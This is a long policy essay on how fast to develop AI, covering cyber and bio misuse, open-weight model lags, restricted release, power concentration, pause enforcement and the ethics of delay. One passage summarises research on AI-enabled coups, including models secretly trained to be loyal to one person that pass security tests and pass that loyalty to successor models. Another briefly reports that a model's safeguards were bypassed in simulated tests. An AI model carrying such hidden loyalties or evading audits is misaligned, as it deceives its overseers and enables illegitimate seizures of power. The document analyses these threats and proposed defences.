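Once a developer fixes a flaw in a program, it can send the fix to every user at almost no cost, but attackers can still exploit the flaw until users install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that an open-weight model could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Faster delivery would give attackers much less time to do this.

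Defence against a new disease needs vaccines, treatments, stockpiles of protective equipment, and buildings with good ventilation and air filters, none of which can be sent out like a software fix. Scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but mass vaccination didn't begin in Britain or the United States until December, and even that was exceptionally fast. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He thinks biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks of 2026, and that faster approvals could help with defence.

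AI could design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, build factories and deliver the doses. A biological attack also takes physical work, though, and study results differ on how much AI helps. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a RAND study, teams planned attacks on paper, and experts found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with an AI model and those of teams with only the internet. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities.

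An AI model's ability to answer biology questions well doesn't guarantee that a beginner can use its answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out either no benefit or a substantial one. It also used models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable.

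If a lack of hands-on skill still stops most would-be biological attackers, there may be time to build physical defences. Stockpiles and air filters work against many diseases, and work on them can start without more capable AI models. Someone who worries mainly about biology could therefore want AI slowed until these defences are in place, while someone who worries mainly about software wants defenders to have the best models as soon as possible.

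### A head start of eight months

Suppose a leading company develops a model with a dangerous new capability. Its competitors are eight months behind and will release their versions to anyone, including attackers. The leader gives its model only to trusted defenders, who need six months with it to prepare.

| What happens | Defenders get the capability | Attackers get it | Time to prepare | Result |
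|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader goes at full speed and restricts release | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months | 2 months to spare |
| Leader goes at full speed and releases to everyone | Month 0 | Month 0 | None | 6 months short |
| Leader alone delays by four months | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 months | 2 months short |
| Leader delays by four months, and followers depend on copying it | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months | 2 months to spare |
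| Everyone works at half speed after month 0 | Month 0 | Month 16 | 16 months | 10 months to spare |

Fear of misuse can therefore be a reason for speed, restricted release or a general slowdown. In the third row, the leader's caution halves the defenders' head start. But in the second row, speed doesn't help defenders because the leader gives attackers the model too, so anyone who wants the leader to hurry to help defenders should also want it to restrict access.

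The third and fourth rows differ on whether followers depend on the leader. If half of the followers' progress comes from copying, a four-month delay by the leader delays them by two months, and defenders get exactly the six months they need. There is some evidence of copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. That is an allegation by one side in a trade dispute, and even if true, it wouldn't show how far behind Moonshot would have been without those outputs.

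The calculation also depends on how long defence takes. If it took 18 months, as it easily could in biology, defenders would have too little time in every row. A general slowdown would then come closest to giving them enough time, unless they could start before the model existed. If every developer paused for four months before month 0, the gap would stay at eight months, but defenders would have four more months for work that doesn't require the new model.

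### How far behind open-weight models are

Eight months is slightly longer than current estimates of the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it for the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

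Measures of general ability often give shorter gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares each open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that did equally well on a combined index. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. The current leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

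Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that shares such a model with defenders can give them a longer head start than the public gap suggests. But in the timing example, if the true head start is four months and defenders need six, they don't have enough time even with the leader building at full speed. The leader could help only by getting further ahead, and a slowdown that covered the followers might help more.

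### What defenders did with the time

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing it publicly, because the model could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

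Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Many more fixes were expected, since the usual deadline is 90 days, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives much worse figures for November. Of 37,966 flaws on Anthropic's public list, only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Many findings may also be minor or not yet checked.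 Even so, open-source software looks more like the earlier table's column where defenders don't keep up.

People are a large part of the bottleneck. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles security reports for many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks from 17 September to give its volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of this work, and that September was the foundation's busiest month for published flaws despite the pause. A faster leader would give these volunteers more flaws to fix but no more time. Funding maintainers might help more than speeding up or slowing down AI development, and so might AI that writes reliable fixes, which many of Anthropic's partners already use.

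The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other companies would have similar models in 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Z.ai released a similar model, the open-weight GLM-5.3, in August. The June post also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so restricted release had reached only a tiny fraction of them.

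Z.ai had at first held back the weights for safety reasons. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason. The company added several layers of protection, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, though they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

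Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which tools an attacker used. The defenders' head start may also have prevented some attacks.

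### Removing the dangerous skills

A developer can also try to release a capable model without its most dangerous skills. As AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro as fears grew about AI-powered attacks. It removed cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

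| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because a model that is very good at writing and understanding code needs little special training to find weaknesses in it. Someone with the weights could probably also restore some of the missing skill.

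Moonshot's restraint would also matter more if every open-weight developer made the same cuts. Moonshot reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker who found Kimi too weak could download that model instead.

### Building defences with AI

Amodei accepts that AI can help attackers but thinks it can also help defenders. In November he wrote that AI systems, used well, are likely to be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This gives careful developers a reason to stay near the frontier even if someone else would build the same systems anyway, though Amodei also calls for pacing.

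The main objection is that a careful developer may create the problem it is trying to solve. If followers copy its models, its progress gives both attackers and defenders better tools sooner. The argument also depends on defenders being able to use what they are given, and open-source maintainers are struggling to do so. It is strongest where followers would have reached the capability anyway and defenders can act on a warning within months.

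In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin calls for selectively speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as clean indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Someone who agrees with him can want biosecurity research to go much faster and frontier AI to go more slowly, so asking whether they support acceleration won't reveal much about their views.

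Sorting technologies into offensive and defensive is hard when a single AI model can be both. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws for defenders, but the same skill would also help attackers find them. Selective acceleration works better for air filters, which have almost no use in an attack. Buterin, a strong supporter of defensive technology, also recognises that defences may not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

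In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what happens if defence never catches up. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing people from using them.

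The risk that someone will use a weapon depends on how many people can make it. If one person in a million would use it in any given year, the chance that at least one person does so that year is about 0.1% when 1,000 people can make it and about 63% when a million can. Perfectly aligned AI that gave all its users this ability would increase the risk, because it would do what the few people willing to use the weapon asked.

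Someone who believes that such a technology is coming and that no defence will work will see almost no value in a few months' head start. They will want to keep the capability from spreading at all, perhaps by stopping the AI research that leads to it. But nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, and Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved that it is. Tabarrok's historical evidence gives some reason for doubt, although a civilisation that had discovered one might not have survived to record it. The main objection to acting on Bostrom's hypothesis is that his remedies, which include extensive surveillance and much stronger global government, could themselves be disastrous.

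## Concentration of power as a reason for and against slowing

Many people who worry about AI also fear extensive surveillance and a strong global government, and some of them oppose a pause for that reason. In one online exchange, an opponent of a pause put the chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and a supporter of a well-timed slowdown put it at about 6%. The opponent thought enforcing a pause could create a much less free world, while the supporter thought a slowdown would probably leave power less concentrated than a fast advance would. They also disagreed about how bad an AI takeover would be if people survived it.

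Solving alignment doesn't remove the risk of power concentration (P in the sum of losses for each speed), because a small group could use perfectly obedient AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

Control of a large share of AI by a few actors isn't a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how their influence would become harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail. It adds that spreading powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe either.

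### Four possible holders

People who fear concentrated power often have different holders in mind:

| Who gains the power | Why slowing might help | Why slowing might hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Rivals and regulators have time to respond to its lead | Safety rules might keep new competitors out |
| A government | Legislatures have time to limit automated surveillance | It could turn the powers that enforce a pause on its citizens |
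| A leader within a government | Safeguards can be ready before AI replaces soldiers and officials | Emergency control over AI gives the leader another weapon |
| A foreign state | A slowdown that binds everyone stops any state pulling far ahead | A slowdown that doesn't bind it lets it catch up |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies gaining power through data and computing resources, and states through surveillance and automated administration, with similar results for everyone else. A leader gaining power is a separate case, because a government can be strong without one person controlling it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own values and interests, which limits what an American president can do. AI systems that replaced them might not impose that limit.

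Suppose Clara accepts all of Ana's figures on misalignment, so both expect a year's slowdown to remove 3.5 points of that risk. They also agree that power concentration adds 8 points of loss at the current speed. They disagree about what the slowdown does to each part of it:

| Possible holder | Current speed, both | After the slowdown, Ana | After the slowdown, Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4 | 2 | 3 |
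| The government enforcing the slowdown | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A leader within a government | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A foreign state | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 6.5 | 12 |

Ana expects the slowdown to reduce total loss by 5 points, while Clara expects it to increase total loss by half a point. Asking how much they worry about power concentration wouldn't reveal this difference, because both would answer "8 points".

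### How a fast advance could give one group control

If AI made research ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's rate, while courts and legislatures would still work at their usual speed.

A temporary lead can become permanent if its holder uses it to take things that others can't easily get back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a country or company that buys up land, rare minerals or sites for power generation before others see how valuable they will be. Outsiders may not know the lead exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments have little insight into the models companies use internally, which would let a group plotting to seize power move quickly and in secret.

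Coups have usually needed many people: soldiers to carry out orders, officials to keep the state running, and others who choose not to resist. The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need.

A head of state or a general could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Nobody would be left in the chain of command to refuse an illegal order.

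The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If the model passed its security tests, the armed forces might install it in their robots, where it could later act on its loyalty. If AI systems were training their own successors by then, the plotter would need few human accomplices, and each model could pass the loyalty on to the next.

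Exclusive access can be dangerous even if the models have no special loyalty to anyone. A few senior people in a company or government keep the best models for themselves and use the models' skill at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to gather power until they can take over.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised model can't control everything. LawAI, a research institute, would also require Congress to vote on major uses of AI in the executive branch before they go ahead, loosely as the Senate now confirms senior officials.

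Most of these safeguards take time to put in place, which is the best argument for slowing down based on concentration of power. Someone has to invent audits that can find a well-hidden loyalty, and a legislature has to pass the laws. Slowing down achieves little, though, if nobody uses the extra time for this work.

The effect on concentration of power also depends on whether companies slow training or release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Keeping such a model private reduces misuse but gives a few people exclusive access. If companies release models more slowly but train them as fast as ever, the gap between the models insiders can use and those available to everyone else grows. Slowing training doesn't have this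 effect, so someone who fears an AI company's leaders could support slower training and oppose slower release.

### What it would take to enforce a pause

Opponents of a global pause argue that only a very powerful authority could enforce one, and that this authority might never give up its power. In an online debate, one opponent put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause worked, and the chance of catastrophe from alignment failure at 1% to 2%. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, then by these estimates a successful pause would remove at most 2 percentage points of risk and add roughly 30 to 40.

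The 30% chance of tyranny from enforcement matters more here than the 2% alignment risk. Given that 30%, someone who put the alignment risk at 25% would still reject a pause that removed all of that risk. If they thought enforcement carried only a 1% chance of tyranny, they might accept the pause even with an alignment risk of 2%. The opponent allowed that an ordinary treaty with inspections might be enough, but thought a global government would very probably be necessary.

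The main reply is that inspectors would need to monitor chips rather than people. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could keep a register of these buildings, measure their power use and heat, and check which models run there and who pays, all without reading anyone's messages. Inspectors already visit nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons without producing a world government, though a few countries built them anyway.

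This reply is convincing for a short pause on the largest training runs. It gets weaker as the pause goes on, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. It would take about 3,700 chips after three years and about 400 after five. Inspectors could at first monitor a few hundred well-known buildings, but later they would have to find sites small enough to fit in a room.

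Stricter proposals start closer to that point. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including those at many university departments. It would also restrict some kinds of research. Limits on research would remove most of the jump that might follow a pause, but they are also the hardest part to enforce without watching people, since a better training method can be an idea in someone's notebook. Someone who wants to avoid both the jump and a surveillance state may have to settle for a shorter pause or accept some of the jump.

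The supporter of a slowdown in the opening exchange thought enforcement might even spread power out. If a handful of people would otherwise control the most capable AI, a one- or two-year slowdown that makes them answer to several governments gives more people a say. That seems right if the governments can check one another, but much less so if enforcement falls to a single agency that reports to a single leader.

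A pause might also protect the companies that are ahead when it starts, depending on its design. If it sets a ceiling on capability, followers can keep working until they reach the ceiling, and the leaders lose their advantage. The leaders keep their advantage if the pause works by licences that only they can get.

If the leading developers paused, authoritarian states could catch up, just as smaller companies could. People who say a pause would both entrench the leaders and let China draw level must therefore be assuming that it would bind newcomers at home but not foreign developers. A badly designed national law could do that, but an international ceiling with inspections would avoid both problems if it held.

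### Who sets the pace

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four largest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. This encouraged people who fear an uncontrolled race, but people who fear the companies took it to mean that four chief executives were deciding how fast the world should get AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects on these grounds. He believes Amodei is sincerely worried, and he agrees that a few unregulated companies racing for market share is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he thinks companies can't be trusted to police themselves, and he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

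Karpf mainly objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose very large fines, while evaluators at an AI company would be there by invitation. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earned the same, he thinks the money would come from people invested in Anthropic. He thinks the result would look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

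Karpf is right that voluntary inspection gives an inspector little power, but an evaluator with no authority can still usefully tell the public what it finds, if the company can't edit the report. Part of his criticism has also been weaker since November, when Amodei proposed giving the government power to block training and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Karpf's question of who writes the law remains open.

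Public evaluators can be weak too. OpenAI's June blueprint would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before each release. Khan points out that CAISI couldn't block a release and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore hardly slow developers down. The blueprint also relies on private assessors, but a government team might be faster and more independent, since it would have only about five frontier developers to cover.

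Someone who shares Karpf's distrust could want a much slower pace than Amodei does, as long as someone else sets it, so none of this is an argument for building AI faster.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't.

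A fixed compliance cost does burden small companies more. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. But this matters only if small companies would have to comply. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system, and that Sacks predicted the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

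A fixed threshold reaches smaller companies over time. Suppose a training run of that size costs $15 million now. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.49 times a year, the same run will cost about $2 million in five years. Congress could avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier moves. But better methods also make small models more dangerous, and a rising threshold would miss them. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and customise.

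The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits cost small companies proportionally more, but the 60-to-90-day waiting period mostly affects companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. A rule can help both the public and whoever proposed it, so showing that Anthropic would benefit doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

In most versions of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer competitors reduces the danger. If regulatory capture led to a law that drove out small developers, the law could therefore make a disaster less likely while also leaving power in fewer hands.

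People who fear capture disagree on the remedy. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He prefers product liability, where companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system of approvals. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

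Liability can deter ordinary harms without giving an agency control over who may train which models. It works badly against concentration of power, because nobody can sue a group that has taken control of the courts, and a company that expects AI to make it dominant has little reason to fear damages.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows how hard it is to say which side's power is the danger. The dispute, described in Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), began after Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic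 a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, ruling that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider Claude a national-security risk.

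On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the secretary did not give the notice or the chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

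Someone who worries about a government leader concentrating power will see Anthropic's conditions as a check on that leader. If AI takes over work that soldiers and analysts might have refused to do, a supplier's refusal replaces some of their refusals, and the designation punishes the supplier for refusing. Someone who worries about the power of companies will see an unelected executive telling an elected government how to defend the country. Both views have merit, and the second would apply equally to a company whose conditions were worse than Anthropic's.

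The case also bears on how fast to build AI. On 20 November, 38 days after the petition, the full court had still not decided whether to rehear it. If AI research were running ten times faster than today, a developer would have made about a year's progress at today's pace in that time. Courts can do little to correct an abuse of power if its results become irreversible before they rule.

But it also gives people a reason to be wary of Amodei's plan, which would let the government block training. The government could then threaten to block a company's next model when the company refuses an unrelated request. Amodei is proposing to give that power to a government his company is suing. His position can still be consistent, since he may think an unregulated race is a greater risk than abuse of this power, or that a well-written law would prevent the abuse.

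Government intervention without a dedicated law may be worse. A commentary by LawAI argues that the government is regulating AI companies through legal powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the companies, and that Congress should replace those powers soon. If officials will intervene anyway, a law that defines when they may do so limits the government as well as the companies.

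### Slowing together under public oversight

A slowdown could avoid many of these objections if it covered all frontier developers at once, because no company could then use it to get ahead and the pace would not be up to a single chief executive. People who fear that companies will gain too much power would also want the law to cover models that developers use internally, and the government to choose and pay the evaluators, possibly with a levy on frontier developers.

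People who fear government power would want limits on how the government enforces a slowdown. The law could confine inspections to large clusters, specify what evidence justifies blocking a training run, and give the developer a quick hearing in court. Each block could lapse after 90 days unless a judge renewed it. A slowdown that lapses by default is less useful to someone who wants permanent control, but it is also easier for companies to wait out.

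The milder parts have some political support. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as a bill for oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Sacks said some ideas in the draft he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. VandeHei and Allen found in December that Congress had passed no new law.

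Clara would probably need more than this. An American law could reduce the 3 points of risk she assigns to the government enforcing the slowdown, but most of the increase she expects from a foreign state would remain unless China slowed too. If an agreement with inspections in both countries lowered the first figure to 1 and the second to 2, her total for power concentration would be 8, the same as at the current speed. She would then want the slowdown for the same reason as Ana, the 3.5-point reduction in misalignment risk.

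## What delay costs and whose interests count

Ana and Clara want different speeds because they expect different things to happen. Two people who agree on every forecast can also want different speeds, because they disagree about how bad each outcome would be. That disagreement mostly affects D, the loss from delay in the sum of losses, and how it compares with the loss from extinction.

The person-affecting view counts only people who are alive now or will exist whatever anyone decides. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people. The impersonal view also counts people who may never exist, which makes extinction far worse because it would prevent all future generations.

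### A year of ordinary deaths

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of those alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.7% of living people. Each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 1% of them. If we count only the lives of people alive today, the delay must lower extinction risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

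On the impersonal view, these deaths matter just as much, but the loss of every future generation would be far worse. The main danger of waiting is that some other disaster ends civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that risk at about 0.1% a year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points.

Ana expects a one-year delay to remove 3.5 points of risk, so she should want it on either view. The two views lead to different conclusions about such a delay only if it removes between about 0.1 and 0.7 points.

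People who count only the living and people who also count future generations disagree much more about long delays than short ones, because each extra year tends to remove less risk than the one before. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% and that safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year removes 2 points, and the eleventh removes just under 0.7. The person who counts only the living should stop waiting after about 10 years, and the other after about 29.

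The 0.7-point threshold generously assumes that AI would prevent every death. If it would prevent only half, the threshold falls to 0.35 points. A lag between building the AI and delivering its cures may make little difference, because even if testing and delivery take five years, delaying the AI by one year still delays the cures by one year.

Some of the benefits may not need superintelligence. Ralston (2026) argues in *Stop!* that developers can save lives with specialised models, citing self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If such models could prevent a third of the deaths during a pause, the threshold would fall to about 0.47 points. Whether they could depends on the design of the pause. A halt on training the largest general models would let this work continue, but a strict limit on chips might not.

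Someone who thinks only about their own survival could have almost any threshold, depending on their age:

| Whose interests count | Chance of dying, or of civilisation ending, during a year's delay | Points of extinction risk the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.05% to 0.08% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| All future generations | About 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Everyone alive now | About 0.7% | 0.7 |
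| An 85-year-old | About 10% | 10 |

A selfish 20-year-old therefore ends up close to the impersonal view, while a selfish 85-year-old would often want to hurry even if a year's delay reduced the risk by several percentage points. Few people are that selfish, though: many old people care about their grandchildren, and many young people care about their parents.

### Safety before speed

The best-known argument for the impersonal view's patience is in Bostrom's *Astronomical waste* (2003). It starts with an apparent case for speed. Advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a huge number of potential lives worth living.

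Delay loses some of the lives a good future could contain, but extinction would lose all of them. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of it, the same loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, and that standard utilitarians should put all their effort into making technological development safe rather than fast. He thought utilitarians who hold the person-affecting view should accept a modified version of this conclusion.

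The argument holds only if twice as many happy people is twice as good, people in the distant future matter as much as people today, and a civilisation that waited would be as good as one that didn't. People reject these assumptions for different reasons. One opponent of long pauses has objected to the last, arguing that if human values are so fragile that a slightly wrong AI would ruin the future, thousands of years of cultural change might ruin it too.

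### Bostrom's 2026 paper

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when x is below about 97%.

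That figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is no argument against waiting five years. It also assumes that superintelligence would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

In Bostrom's model of how long to delay AI, 2.5% of people die each year, a constant rate that gives an average of 40 years left to live. In reality, the chance of dying is low for most people and rises with age, so the model makes a short delay look more than three times as harmful as it is.

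This greatly changes some of Bostrom's results. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, he recommends waiting about eight months. Putting 0.7% into the same formula gives about 12 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but it is much closer to the 10 years from the plain count. So a person could accept his view of whose interests count and still want a far longer delay than he recommends.

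Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and allowing for this makes the best waits longer. Giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best waits shorter, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

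### Häggström's objections

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled by Bostrom's paper, partly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about the distant future. Bostrom says he has left the impersonal view for later. Häggström thinks this gives Bostrom a way to disown reckless conclusions, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. In a note posted with the paper, Bostrom says that he had planned to cover both views but dropped the impersonal one for length, and that he might never get to it.

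A stronger objection is that Bostrom misdescribes the people he counts. He mainly measures how long and how well they live, but many also want humanity to continue after they die. He considers people's concern for one another but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the old and the young care about each other. Häggström replies that this covers only people who are already alive and leaves out his own concern for future generations.

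Including that concern would lower the threshold and would still fit the person-affecting view. If people on average cared half as much about humanity's survival as about their own, extinction would be 1.5 times as bad for them, and a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.47 points.

It is hard to say how much people care about future generations. One critic pointed out online that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on their present citizens, and often leave later generations with large debts. Both points seem right, but people can care less about future generations than about those alive now and still care whether future generations exist.

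Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He expects most people to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. The surgery analogy supports his objection, because surgeons don't operate on competent adults who refuse.

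However, the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. This answers Häggström only if imposing a new danger on people is no worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. Someone who thinks it is worse will require consent for launching superintelligence but not for waiting, even if they accept all of Bostrom's figures.

### Whether a pause would become permanent

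All of these comparisons assume that people eventually build the technology. If a pause never ended, the loss could be much larger than a few years of avoidable deaths.

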